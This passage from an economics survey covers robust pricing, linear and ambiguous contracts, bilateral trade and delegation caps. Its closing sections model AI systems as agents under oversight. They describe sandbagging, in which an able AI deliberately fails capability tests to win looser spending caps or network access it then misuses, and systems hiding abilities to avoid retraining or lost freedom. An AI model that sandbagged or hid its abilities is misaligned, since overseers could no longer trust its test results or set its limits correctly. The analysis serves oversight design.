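Each customer does best with the option in its own row. A customer with a value of 2, for example, gains 0.58 on average from the second option, 0.50 from the third, 0.42 from the first and 0.32 from the fourth. The chance of getting the item serves the same purpose as quantity did in the supplier's menu.

Bergemann and Schlag (2008), in *Pricing without Priors*, consider a seller with another sensible aim besides a guaranteed percentage, which is to minimize its largest possible *regret*, the difference between the customer's value and what the seller earns. The best policy is again a random price, but now between 1.47 and 4, with density 1/*p*. Customers with low values can't cause much regret, so this seller sets prices too high for them.

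| Pricing rule | Revenue if value is 1 | If value is 2 | If value is 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Random price with the best guaranteed percentage | 0.42 | 0.84 | 1.68 | 2.32 |
| Random price with the smallest regret | 0 | 0.53 | 2.53 | 1.47 |

A seller who wants the highest guaranteed revenue charges 1. Hartline prefers percentages because they remain meaningful when the seller doesn't know whether it is dealing in cents or in millions. Guaranteed revenue disappears as possible values fall toward zero, and regret grows without limit as they rise. One objection is that a percentage depends on where zero is set, while adding a constant to all of people's payoffs doesn't change their behavior. Hartline replies that making no sale is a natural zero.

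Even a little information about the market helps the seller a lot. Suppose the seller learns what one randomly chosen past customer was willing to pay, and charges that amount. If each further customer the seller tries to reach adds less revenue than the one before, this price earns on average at least half as much as the best fixed price. When customers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best price is 0.5 and earns 0.25, while charging the past customer's value earns 1/6 on average, or two thirds as much. *Robust Competitive Ratio for Deterministic Monopoly Pricing* (2025) recommends fixed prices to sellers with partial knowledge of the market because they are simple and still perform well.

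### Not knowing what the agent can do

A principal may also be unsure what the agent can do. As mentioned earlier, paying the agent a fixed share of the output gives the principal a guarantee in this case. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) derives that guarantee and proves that no other single contract offers a better one.

Suppose a firm knows of one action that produces 100 on average and costs the agent 25. If the firm pays a share α of the output, the agent can make 100α − 25 from that action, so its average pay must be at least that much, whatever else it can do. For every dollar the firm pays, it keeps (1 − α)/α dollars. Its average profit is therefore at least

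(1 − α)/α × (100α − 25) = 125 − 100α − 25/α.

A 50% share guarantees 25, the highest possible value. A 40% share guarantees only 22.5, and a 60% share guarantees 23.3.

The firm can end up with as little as 25. Suppose the agent has discovered a way to produce slightly more than 50 at no cost. With a half share, it earns slightly more than 25 this way, compared with 25 from the known action, so it switches and leaves the firm with about 25. If the firm were sure the agent could only take the known action or idle, it would pay a share of 25% and keep 75. The half share leaves the firm 50 when the agent takes the known action, so the protection costs it 25.

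Bonuses offer less protection. Suppose the known action produces either 200 or nothing, with equal probability, and the firm pays a bonus of 100 for any output of at least 100. The agent again makes 25 from the known action. But if the agent can also produce exactly 100 slightly more than one time in four, at no cost, it prefers to do that, and the firm pays out all of the output as bonuses. The firm's guarantee falls from 25 to nothing.

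Carroll's proof starts from any contract and improves it. The firm doesn't know what the agent will do, but it knows the least that the agent will accept. To turn this minimum into a guarantee of its own, the firm needs a link between the agent's pay and its profit. On a graph of pay against output, Carroll draws a straight line that touches the contract's worst case and never falls below the contract. The firm uses this line as its new contract. The line pays at least as much as the old contract at every level of output, so the agent's minimum can't fall. The firm's profit also rises with the agent's pay along the line, so the firm's guarantee is at least as good as before. If the line includes a fixed payment, the firm can drop it and pay only the share.

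The survey by Dütting and colleagues describes another case where a linear contract gives the principal the best guarantee. The principal knows what each action costs the agent and how much it produces on average, but not how the output varies around that average. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) studies the same kind of uncertainty, about how effort turns into results.

These guarantees matter less to a principal who knows the agent's options well. In the opening example of ordinary and hard work, the best share leaves the principal 3 on average, while a payment for the better result leaves it 3.5. With *n* possible actions, the best contract can earn the principal up to *n* times as much as the best share.

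### Drawing the share at random

The firm can raise its guarantee by drawing the agent's share of the output at random, as the seller did with the price. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the firm should still offer the agent a share of the output, and finds the best way to draw it. In this example, the firm draws a share α between 0 and 61.8%, with density proportional to 1/(1 − α), and tells the agent the share before the agent acts. This guarantees the firm an average of 38.2 instead of 25.

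When the agent's share rises by one percentage point, its best possible profit rises by about 1% of the output it produces. Adding up the output over shares from 0 to 61.8% therefore gives the total rise in the agent's profit. At a share of 0, the agent's best possible profit is 0. At 61.8%, it is at least 61.8 − 25 = 36.8, from the known action, so the total rise is at least 36.8. The firm keeps only 1 − α of the output, but the density offsets this by giving more weight to higher shares. The firm's average profit is therefore at least 36.8 / ln(1/0.382) = 36.8 / 0.962 ≈ 38.2.

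The random share sometimes does worse than the half share. If the agent can only idle or take the known action, the random share still earns 38.2 on average, but the half share earns 50. In other examples, the improvement in the guarantee can be arbitrarily large.

Unlike the company that chose between solar and wind partly at random, this firm doesn't need to commit to the draw, because every share between 0 and 61.8% earns it the same amount in the situation it is guarding against. A menu doesn't improve the guarantee either, even though only the agent knows what it can do. The menu for suppliers helped because the buyer knew the odds of each type and could weigh its losses with one against its gains with another.

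The random share protects the firm only if the agent's options are fixed before the draw. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that if the worst case can depend on the share drawn, Carroll's analysis applies and the best guarantee is 25 again. They think it is reasonable to assume that a draw just before the offer doesn't change what the agent can do. The assumption is weaker when the agent has time to look for new options after it learns its share. Random prices depend on a similar assumption, that the customer's value doesn't change with the price drawn.

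### Experts who play safe

Agents also hedge when they dislike risk. The analyst who forecast a solar subsidy cared only about her average payment, so the quadratic rule made honesty her best choice. Suppose instead that she dislikes risk and that her satisfaction is the square root of the payment, a common way to model caution. She believes that the government will renew the subsidy with probability 0.7. An honest report pays 0.91 if the subsidy is renewed and 0.51 if not. Her best report is about 0.65, which pays 0.88 or 0.58. It lowers her average payment by only 0.0025 but narrows the gap between the two outcomes from 0.40 to 0.30. If she believed the probability was 0.9, she would report about 0.83.

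If the company knew how cautious she was, it could correct for this by paying her the square of the quadratic score, since the square root of that payment is the original score. But her attitude to risk is usually hidden knowledge as well, and it depends on her finances. The figures above assume she has no other money. With savings ten times the largest payment, she would report 0.696, which is almost honest.

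An outside stake in the event distorts her report further. Suppose she owns shares that pay 1 if the government renews the subsidy. She then reports about 0.58, because a lower report insures her by paying more if the shares are worthless. If her investment instead paid 1 when the subsidy ended, she would report 0.74. A company that received these reports from two analysts would think they disagreed, although both believe the probability is 0.7. An expert who cared only about the average payment would ignore such stakes, as long as her forecast had no influence on the government's decision.

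One remedy is to pay in lottery tickets. The company uses the analyst's quadratic score, which lies between 0 and 1, as her chance of winning a fixed prize. She either wins the prize or doesn't, so she does best by maximizing her chance of winning, which means reporting her true belief. The company doesn't need to know how cautious she is. But lottery tickets don't solve the problem of outside stakes, because the prize is worth more to her when her investments have failed. The table shows her report for a belief of 0.7 and a prize of 1.

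| Outside stake | Report if paid in money | Report if paid in lottery tickets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Gains 1 if the subsidy is renewed | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Gains 1 if the subsidy ends | 0.74 | 0.85 |

When she has an outside stake, paying her in tickets makes her report less accurate than paying her in money. A fixed prize is a large gamble compared with a payment that varies only a little, so she can use it to insure herself more.

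In experiments, people do hedge like this, but mainly when the opportunity is obvious. Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann, Alexander Koch and Hans-Theo Normann compared players who could use their stated beliefs to insure themselves against losses in a game with players who couldn't. They reported in 2010 that many players hedged when the opportunity was prominent, but that hedging was otherwise not a major problem. In 2013, Olivier Armantier and Nicolas Treich found that larger payments and outside stakes distorted people's reports under proper scoring rules. Paying people in lottery tickets has worked less well in practice than in theory. David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson found in 2022 that people paid with lottery tickets reported less truthfully when they had detailed information about the incentives, and that their errors leaned toward the middle of the scale. Risk aversion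 can't explain those errors, so some of the caution in people's forecasts probably comes from confusion about the rules.

Some experts don't have a single probability in mind. Suppose an analyst thinks only that the chance of renewal is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8, and judges each report by the lowest average payment it could bring. Under the quadratic rule, she reports 0.6. If her range were 0.4 to 0.9, she would report 0.5, which pays 0.75 whatever happens, and the company couldn't tell her apart from an analyst who is sure the chance is one half. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) describes a way to find her range. The analyst divides a stake between a bet on the event and a bet against it, at various odds. If one bet is better throughout her range, she puts everything on it. Otherwise, she splits her stake so that she gets the same return whether or not the event happens,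 and the odds at which she does this reveal her range.

### Contracts that leave the agent guessing

A principal can exploit an agent's fear of the worst case by leaving a contract vague. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) gives examples such as "due diligence" in a service contract and "research productivity and excellence" in a university's promotion rules. Lawyers and economists often attribute such phrases to the difficulty of writing precise terms, but a principal may also prefer vague terms.

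One of the paper's examples can be told as a story about a salesperson. A firm wants a new client in either the north or the south, and the client would be worth 2 to it. Covering both regions costs the salesperson 0.75 and always produces one client, who is equally likely to be in either region. Covering only one region costs 0.25 and produces a client there half the time. The firm sees where the client is but not which regions the salesperson covered.

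With a clear contract, the firm has to pay a commission of 1. The salesperson then makes 0.25 by covering both regions and no more than that by covering one, and the firm keeps 1. Suppose the contract instead promises 1.5 for a client in the "priority region" without saying which region that is. A salesperson who covers both has a one-in-two chance of finding a client there, so the average commission is 0.75, which just covers the cost. A salesperson who covers only the north loses 0.25 if the priority region is the south. If the salesperson judges each plan by its worst case, covering both regions is the best choice, and the firm keeps 1.25 instead of 1.

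The threat is credible because the firm pays 0.75 on average whichever region it names, so it has no reason to prefer one. The gain can be much larger than in this example. If no outcome has negative value to the principal and the agent has *n* possible actions, a vague contract can earn the principal up to *n* − 1 times as much as the best clear one. Sometimes it leaves both sides better off, because it makes more valuable work cheap enough for the principal to pay for.

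A salesperson can undo the scheme by tossing a coin to decide which region to cover. Whichever region the firm has in mind, the salesperson has a one-in-two chance of covering it and, if so, a one-in-two chance of finding a client there. The average commission is 1.5/4 = 0.375, so after the cost of 0.25 the salesperson makes 0.125, whereas covering both regions makes nothing. To get both regions covered again, the firm would have to raise the average payment to 1, as in the clear contract. Dütting and colleagues prove in general that a principal gains nothing from ambiguity if the agent can randomize in this way. A salesperson who thought each region equally likely to be the priority wouldn't need the coin, because covering only the north would also make 0.125 on average.

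The statistician Howard Raiffa used the coin argument in 1961 against the idea that people should fear unknown odds more than known ones. Critics doubt that tossing a coin removes the uncertainty. Once the coin comes up north, a salesperson who looks at the worst case again sees a possible loss of 0.25 and no longer wants to go. The coin therefore works as a hedge only for an agent who sticks to the plan after seeing how it landed.

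Agents who can't do this may prefer a linear contract, because the principal gains nothing by leaving its terms vague. If the contract doesn't specify whether the salesperson's share is 10% or 15%, the salesperson plans on 10%, which pays less at every level of sales. The firm could get the same work by writing 10% into the contract. Dütting and colleagues prove that a class of contracts rules out gains from vagueness only if, for any two contracts in it, one pays at least as much as the other for every outcome. A class in which both the fixed payment and the share can vary fails this test. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025) studies what a principal can achieve when it can leave only a limited number of payment formulas open.

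### When both sides know something

In many deals, each side knows something that the other doesn't. Suppose a seller's cost and a buyer's value are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each side knows only its own number. They should trade whenever the value is higher than the cost, which happens half the time. If they traded in all of those cases, the average gain would be 1/6, counting cases without a trade as zero.

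In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if only the seller knows its cost and only the buyer knows its value, then without an outside subsidy no set of rules can ensure that they trade exactly when the value exceeds the cost. The theorem applies whenever the ranges of possible costs and values overlap and every number in each range is possible. It assumes that both sides take part voluntarily and that each acts in its own interest.

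The information rents from the supplier example show why. If all worthwhile trades take place, a buyer with value *v* trades with probability *v*. A buyer with a slightly higher value could imitate that buyer and gain the difference in value each time it traded, so the rules must leave the higher-value buyer that much more profit. Adding up these increases gives a buyer with value *v* a rent of at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6. By the same reasoning, sellers need an average rent of 1/6. Together the two sides need an average of 1/3, but trade creates an average surplus of only 1/6.

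A subsidy could fill the gap. If the buyer pays the seller's cost and the seller receives the buyer's value, neither side can gain by misreporting, because its own report affects only whether they trade. But someone else must then pay the difference between the two amounts, which is the entire gain from trade and averages 1/6.

In a *double auction*, which Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analyzed in 1983, the buyer and seller submit sealed offers and receive no subsidy. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. Both sides have a reason to shade their offers, since a lower bid or a higher asking price gets the side that makes it a better price if they trade. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.9 bids 0.68 and a seller with a cost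 of 0.3 asks for 0.45, so they trade at 0.57. But if the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's cost is 0.7, the bid is 0.62 and the asking price is 0.72, so they don't trade even though both could have gained.

The bid reaches the asking price only when *v* − *c* is at least 1/4, so the shaded offers block the least valuable 44% of worthwhile trades. The remaining trades produce an average gain of 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or 84%.

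No rules can do better in this example without a subsidy. When the two sides skip trades worth less than 1/4, a buyer with value *v* trades with probability *v* − 1/4 instead of *v*, so the rents shrink. Buyers and sellers each need an average rent of 9/128, which adds up to exactly the 9/64 that trade creates. Allowing smaller trades would again require more rent than trade creates.

The double auction works this well only if both sides coordinate on the right equilibrium. There are others, including one in which every buyer bids 0, every seller asks for 1, and nobody trades. A simpler option is a fixed price of 0.5 that each side can accept or refuse. This gives neither side a reason to shade and keeps 75% of the possible gains, but whoever sets the price has to know roughly where costs and values lie. Hartline notes that even when the price-setter knows the distribution, no fixed price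 guarantees any constant fraction of the gains across all possible distributions.

A designer who knows nothing about costs or values can toss a coin to decide which side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the example, the buyer offers half its value when it wins the toss, and this method also keeps 75% of the possible gains. If the cost and the value are independent, the method achieves at least half of what the best rules without a subsidy could achieve, because each side makes the offer half the time and then earns at least as much as it would under any other rules. Hartline also reports a 2026 proof that the best rules without a subsidy always keep at least half of the gains possible with full information. To choose a good offer, each trader still needs to know how likely the other side's possible costs or values are.

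The losses shrink when there are many buyers and sellers. In a method Preston McAfee published in 1992, the only worthwhile trade that can be lost is the least valuable one, and the traders left out help set the prices for everyone else. With ten worthwhile trades, at least nine take place, and since any lost trade is the least valuable, the market achieves at least 90% of the possible gains.

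## Menus of permissions when ability can be hidden but not faked

In most of the deals so far, the terms of payment sorted the agents or kept them honest. Many principals can't use money this way. A parliament doesn't pay a ministry a bonus for each sound decision, and most employees earn the same salary whichever option they pick. But the principal can still limit the options. The set of actions a principal allows an agent to choose from is a *permission set*, and economists call the problem of designing it the delegation problem. Bengt Holmström set out this problem in his doctoral work in the late 1970s.

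Suppose a firm lets a purchasing manager decide how much stock to order. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, and only the manager learns what it is. The manager hates empty shelves and always wants to order $250,000 more than the right amount. Each side's loss is the square of the difference, in millions of dollars, between the actual order and the one it wants. If the right amount is $400,000 and the manager orders $650,000, the firm loses 0.25², or 0.0625.

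If the firm fixes the order at 0.5, it ignores what the manager knows and loses 0.083 on average. If it lets the manager order freely, every order is 0.25 too large and the firm loses 0.0625. A cap of 0.75 does better than either, with an average loss of 0.042. When the right amount is below 0.5, the manager still orders 0.25 too much. When it is above 0.5, the manager orders 0.75, which is sometimes too much and sometimes too little, but the firm loses only 0.021 on average in those cases.

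The best cap equals the average right amount in the cases where the cap stops the manager from ordering more (Ball and Gao, 2023, *Benefiting from Bias*). A cap of 0.75 limits the manager when the right amount is between 0.5 and 1, a range that averages 0.75. For a manager who wants *b* more than the right amount, the same reasoning gives a cap of 1 − *b*, so a more biased manager gets less freedom. If the bias is 0.5 or more, the firm might as well fix the order at 0.5.

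Holmström proved that no other permission set beats a cap in this setting. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, showed that lotteries over orders don't help either. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that in more general settings an unbroken range of permitted actions is best when the two sides' aims are close enough. They also applied the theory to a regulated monopolist, which is permitted a range of prices.

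### Permission sets with gaps

A cap can be a poor choice when the right amount tends to take one of a few values. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example, restated here for the purchasing manager. The right order is either 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability, and the manager wants to order 0.1 more than the right amount. The firm permits only those two orders. When 0.4 is right, the manager would like 0.5 but settles for 0.4, because 0.9 is much further away. When 0.9 is right, the manager would like 1 but settles for 0.9. The firm therefore gets the right order every time. The best cap is 0.9, but it lets the manager order 0.5 when 0.4 is right, so the firm loses 0.005 on average.

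The best permission set therefore depends on how likely each amount is to be the right one. A firm that knows only the average right amount can hedge, much as the seller in the last section did with a random price. Jia shows that if this average is large enough compared with the manager's bias, the firm gets the best guarantee by drawing the cap at random and announcing it before the manager orders.

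Gaps can also give the agent a reason to gather information. Suppose the manager's bias is 0.1, the cap is 0.9, and the manager has to study the market to learn the right amount. Without a study, the manager orders 0.6. The study reduces the manager's expected loss by 0.081, so a manager who finds the work as unpleasant as a loss of 0.1 won't do it. If the firm also forbids orders between 0.4 and 0.8, an ignorant manager has to order an amount that is probably further off. The study then reduces the manager's expected loss by 0.115, so the manager does it. With an informed manager, the gap raises the firm's expected loss from 0.009 to 0.014, but without the gap the manager would stay ignorant and the firm's expected loss would be 0.093.

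Ball and Gao find that the best permission set has a cap and a gap around the agent's favorite guess whenever the bias is small enough. They also find that the principal may prefer a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, because forbidding the agent's favorite guess hurts the principal less when the principal's own favorite is different.

Sometimes the firm can check what a proposal is worth but can't see the alternatives the manager left out. Suppose the manager finds two projects, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the firm, and always proposes the worse of those the firm would accept. If the firm accepts anything, it gets 0.33 on average. If it insists on a value of at least 0.41, it gets 0.55, compared with 0.67 if it could see both projects. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) reviews the research on this problem. Jon and Robert Kleinberg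 proved in 2018 that a well-chosen minimum secures at least half of what the firm would get by seeing every option. Later work found that no such guarantee is possible when the firm can't check a proposal's value and has to rule options in or out in advance.

### Advice without authority

The firm could instead keep the decision and ask the manager for advice. Economists call messages that cost nothing and prove nothing *cheap talk*. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the adviser then reveals, in effect, only which of several ranges the truth lies in. A manager with a bias of 0.1 can credibly say whether the right amount is above or below 0.3, and the firm then orders 0.65 or 0.15. A manager who knows the right amount is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, and so likes the two orders equally. The firm loses 0.031 on average, compared with 0.009 under a cap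 of 0.9. With a bias of 0.25, the firm learns nothing and loses 0.083, because wherever the boundary between two ranges lies, a manager who knows the right amount is just below it would rather claim it is above.

When the bias is 0.25, the firm therefore does better by granting full discretion, which loses 0.0625, than by asking for advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds more generally that a principal does better by handing over control than by asking for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the principal's uncertainty. Here, advice becomes better once the bias exceeds about 0.29.

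Delegation depends on the firm's commitment to honor the manager's order. When the manager orders 0.6 under the cap of 0.75, the firm can infer that the right amount is 0.35 and would like to cut the order. If the manager expects this, the order becomes only advice.

A firm that can't promise to leave orders alone can still improve on cheap talk, for example by using a mediator. Goltsman and colleagues study a mediator who hears from the manager in private and then makes a recommendation that the firm may ignore. For a bias of 0.25, the mediator could ask the manager whether the right amount is above 0.167. The mediator recommends an order of 0.25 if the answer is no, and if it is yes, recommends 0.583 nine times in ten and 0.25 the rest of the time. The firm follows both recommendations because each equals the average right amount in the cases where the mediator makes it. The randomness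 makes a "yes" less attractive to a manager who needs little stock, and the firm's loss falls to 0.0625.

Kolotilin, Li and Li (2012), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, consider a principal that can rule out some decisions in advance but can't commit to anything else, such as a factory owner whose choice of assembly line makes certain products impossible. The purchasing firm could use a supplier that ships only lots of $312,500 or $687,500. The manager recommends the smaller lot when the right amount is below $250,000 and the larger one otherwise. When the manager recommends the larger lot, the firm would ideally order $625,000, but it accepts because $687,500 is the closest lot available. Its average loss is 0.048, not much more than the 0.042 it would lose with a binding cap.

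### Evidence that an agent can withhold but not forge

Agents can often support their claims with evidence, such as an audited account, a license or a passed exam. *Persuasion* and *verifiable disclosure* are two names for models in which agents can withhold such evidence but can't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces these models to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981.

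In these models, silence can unravel, as the opening section described. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, sellers can prove their quality for free, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If all sellers stayed silent, the price would be 0.5. Those above 0.5 would then prove their quality, which would lower the price silent sellers get to 0.25, and so on down to the worst seller.

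The process stops early if some sellers really have no evidence, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose one seller in four has no evidence, whatever the quality of its product, and buyers can't tell these sellers from the ones who are hiding something. In equilibrium a silent seller gets a price of 1/3, and sellers with evidence disclose it only if their quality is above 1/3. Half of all sellers stay silent. Half of those have no evidence, and their products are worth 1/2 on average. The others are hiding products worth 1/6 on average, so the average for silent sellers is 1/3. If only one seller in a hundred lacked evidence, the price a silent seller gets would fall to 0.09, and far fewer sellers would hide their evidence.

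Both arguments depend on the agent wanting to look able. If looking able would mean less freedom or harder targets, the agent wants to look weak, and unraveling doesn't start. A truly weak agent would like to prove that it is weak but can't do so by failing a test, because an able agent can fail on purpose.

This one-way evidence would not have helped the buyer who offered suppliers a menu of 9 units for 16 or 7 units for 14. The buyer paid information rent to stop the low-cost supplier from posing as a high-cost one, and a test that proves low costs would not prevent this, because the low-cost supplier could hide its ability. The test would only stop a high-cost supplier from posing as a low-cost one, which the high-cost supplier had no wish to do.

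The revelation principle says that a principal need only consider procedures under which agents report honestly. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1986 that it can fail when there are limits on who can imitate whom. Suppose a bank wants to lend to applicants with medium or high incomes but not to those with low incomes. Everyone wants a loan, and applicants can exaggerate their income by one level but not by two. If the bank lends to everyone who reports a medium or high income, applicants with low incomes claim to have medium ones. If it instead lends only to those who report a high income, applicants with medium incomes exaggerate and get loans, while those with low incomes can't exaggerate enough. The bank then lends to exactly the applicants it wants, but this requires those with medium incomes to lie.

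The revelation principle fails in the example because someone with a low income can pass as medium, and someone with a medium income can pass as high, but someone with a low income can't pass as high. The principle holds if anyone who can pass as a second type can also pass as every type that the second type can. The principal then gains nothing by designing a procedure that relies on lies. Certificates that agents can hide but not forge meet this condition. If one agent holds all of a second agent's certificates, and the second holds all of a third's, the first can pass as either of them.

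### Honesty and obedience

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) uses this kind of evidence in a model of delegation to an AI system. In the model, an agent's type has four parts: the actions it can carry out, what it wants, what it believes about the world, and how much more it will learn before it acts. To say that a system "wants" something need only mean that its choices are consistent enough to describe as the pursuit of a goal. One type can claim to be another if it can pass every test the other can pass, so an able system can pose as a weaker one but not the other way round.

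The principal first publishes a rule that links each possible report to instructions and rewards. The principal can also forbid an action, which in the model means attaching an infinite penalty to it. The agent then reports a type, through a statement, a set of test scores or a record from a trial period. After that, it receives its instructions, learns more about the situation and acts.

Because the agent acts after it reports, the rule has to make both honesty and obedience worthwhile. It must also deter the agent from lying in its report and then disobeying, which can benefit the agent even when neither would alone. For example, a system might fail a hacking test on purpose, receive the network access meant for harmless systems, and then use that access to hack. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a version of the revelation principle still holds, so the principal need only consider rules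 under which the agent is both honest and obedient.

Rewards can secure obedience only if the agent's preferences shift in the right direction with what it learns. Suppose the principal wants a system to repair a machine when it finds minor damage and replace it when it finds major damage, but can't observe the damage. The system always prefers replacement, by 3 points when the damage is minor and 5 when it is major. A reward of 4 points for repairing is enough to make it repair minor damage but not major damage. If the system instead preferred replacement by 5 points when the damage was minor and 3 when it was major, no reward would work, because it would have to be at least 5 to get minor damage repaired and at most 3 to get a machine with major damage replaced. Bergemann and colleagues extend this condition to any number of situations and add a similar one for honesty between types.

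How well rewards work also depends on what the principal can measure. If it observes both the action and the situation, it can reward each combination separately and get exactly what it wants. If it observes neither, no reward scheme helps. The firm with the purchasing manager is in between, because it sees the order but not the right amount.

### Spending limits for AI systems of different ability

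Bergemann and colleagues apply the model to *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing worse on a test. Suppose the purchasing firm replaces its manager with an AI system. The system's ability is the largest order it can put together, so a system with an ability of 0.8 can place any order up to $800,000. The firm gives the system trial orders and sets a spending cap based on the largest one it completes. Systems of different ability have different biases, and the firm knows the bias at each level of ability.

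The caps must not shrink as a system demonstrates more ability. If a system that completes a trial order of $1 million gets a lower cap than one that manages only $800,000, an able system can get more freedom by deliberately failing the largest orders. If the caps stay level or rise, no system gains by hiding what it can do.

Suppose a system is equally likely to have an ability of 0.8 or 1. The abler type wants to order 0.1 too much, and the weaker type wants to order 0.5 too much. If the firm knew the types, it would set caps of 0.9 for the abler system and 0.5 for the weaker one. Because these caps rise with ability, the firm can use them even when it doesn't know the types. The weaker system would prefer the higher cap, but it can't complete the trial orders required for it. The firm loses 0.046 on average, the same as if it knew each system's type.

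Now suppose the biases are reversed, 0.1 for the weaker system and 0.5 for the abler one. If the firm knew which system it had, it would let the weaker one order up to its full ability of 0.8 and cap the abler one at 0.5. But if it offers these caps without knowing, the abler system can deliberately fail the larger trial orders and get the cap of 0.8. Bergemann and colleagues show that when bias rises with ability, the firm can do no better than a single cap for everyone, in this case about 0.64. The table compares the firm's average losses.

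| Bias at ability 0.8 and at ability 1 | Caps | Loss from weaker system | Loss from abler system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.009 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.64 for both | 0.092 | 0.021 | 0.057 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.5, if ability can't be hidden | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.047 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.5, if ability can be hidden | 0.010 | 0.119 | 0.065 |
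| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.64 for both | 0.021 | 0.092 | 0.057 |

The best single cap is 0.64, which balances the gains and losses from raising it slightly. The cap *a* changes an order only if the system would otherwise have ordered more. Raising the cap improves these orders when the right amount is above *a*, because they were too small, and worsens them when the right amount is between *a* − *b* and *a*, because they were already too large. The net gain from a small increase is proportional to (1 − *a*)² − *b*². At the best single cap, this gain averages zero over the two types, so (1 − *a*)² equals the average squared bias. That average is (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13, which gives a cap of 1 − √0.13, or 0.64.

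If fewer than one in eight systems were of the more able, more biased type, the best single cap would be 0.8. That cap would give the weaker system all the freedom it can use, but the firm would have to accept some large orders from the more able one.

The firm can sometimes use part of what a test reveals. Suppose there are three equally common types, with abilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 and biases of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. Their ideal caps are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. The middle type would pose as the weakest to get the higher cap, so the firm gives both a cap of 0.64. Neither can pass as the ablest type, which keeps its ideal cap of 0.9. Pooling the two weaker types resembles the pooling of suppliers whose ideal quantities were in the wrong order.

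Bergemann and colleagues consider only caps in this application. They note that a more complicated permission set is sometimes better, but caps came close to the best result in their simulations.

### When nothing can be verified

A system's bias is harder to test than its ability. Bergemann and colleagues also study systems that can all carry out any action but differ in bias, so any type can pose as any other. They prove that if the biases aren't too large, a single cap does at least as well as any menu of permission sets, even sets with gaps. The systems that would most like a looser cap are the ones the principal most wants to restrain, so letting systems choose their own caps is counterproductive. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* reaches the same conclusion for agents in general when the principal dislikes large errors strongly enough. It also shows when offering different terms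 is worthwhile.

A menu can also be useful if agents differ in how well they will understand information that arrives later. In *Optimal Sequential Delegation* (Kováč and Krähmer, 2013), the agent picks a permission set from a menu, receives the information and then chooses an action from that set.

Knowing a system's bias more precisely usually helps the principal, but not always. If the bias is certain to be 0.3, the firm sets a cap of 0.7 and loses 0.054. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the average is the same, but the firm lowers the cap to 0.64 and loses 0.057. The comparison reverses at a higher average bias of 0.35, where the firm loses 0.065 if the bias is certain and 0.064 if it is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5. Here the cap limits the added loss from the more biased version, and the smaller loss from the less biased version outweighs it. Without a cap, uncertainty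 about the bias would always raise the firm's loss. The differences in these examples are tiny.

### Assumptions behind the caps

All of these results require commitment, which is easier when the abler system is less biased. The firm then has no wish to change the caps after the test, because it would choose the same ones if it knew the types, and it only has to resist cutting individual orders. When the abler system is more biased, a test that revealed an ability of 1 would tempt the firm to lower the cap from 0.64 to 0.5, and a system that expected this would hide its ability. The firm can avoid the temptation by not testing, since a test can't improve on the single cap in this case.

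This result depends mostly on the link between ability and bias. The trial orders prove that a system can handle $1 million, but the firm has to infer the system's bias from its belief that abler systems are less biased. If that belief is wrong and the abler system's bias is 0.5, the firm loses 0.142 under the cap of 0.9, instead of the 0.009 it expected. With a fixed order of 0.5, it would have lost only 0.083. If bias varied widely among systems of the same ability, the firm would have to set each cap by the average squared bias at that ability level, and the test would be worth less.

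The tests must also be impossible to fake. A provider that trains a system on the test questions, like the one that trained on the buyer's invoices, can make a weak system look able. When the abler system is the more biased one, a method that reliably exposed hidden ability would let the firm use the caps of 0.8 and 0.5 and reduce its average loss from 0.057 to 0.047.

The model also assumes that the system's preferences are the same during the test and afterwards. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system's measured preferences can depend on the wording of its prompt, and suggest reading their results as conditional on the prompt. However, the system can deceive without planning to. If developers keep retraining systems that reveal an unwanted ability and leave the others alone, the systems that remain will tend not to reveal it.

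The firm in this example tests a system once and sets its cap once. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the model to relationships in which abilities and aims can change and the principal keeps adjusting what it permits. The principal can then reward good conduct with more freedom later and penalize bad conduct with less, but a system that expects to lose freedom by showing its ability has a reason to hide it from the start, as with the ratchet effect. Tian also distinguishes verification, which limits what an agent can claim, from monitoring, which produces evidence about what it does. Better monitoring gives the principal more evidence, but sharing all of it with the agent isn't always the best policy, because what the agent learns can change how it behaves.

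## How menus have worked with people and firms

A menu sorts agents only if the principal sets the terms well and each agent compares the options and picks the best. This is hard to check in ordinary markets, because researchers usually can't see an agent's type any better than the principal can. Laboratory experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter assigns the types.

### Menus in the laboratory

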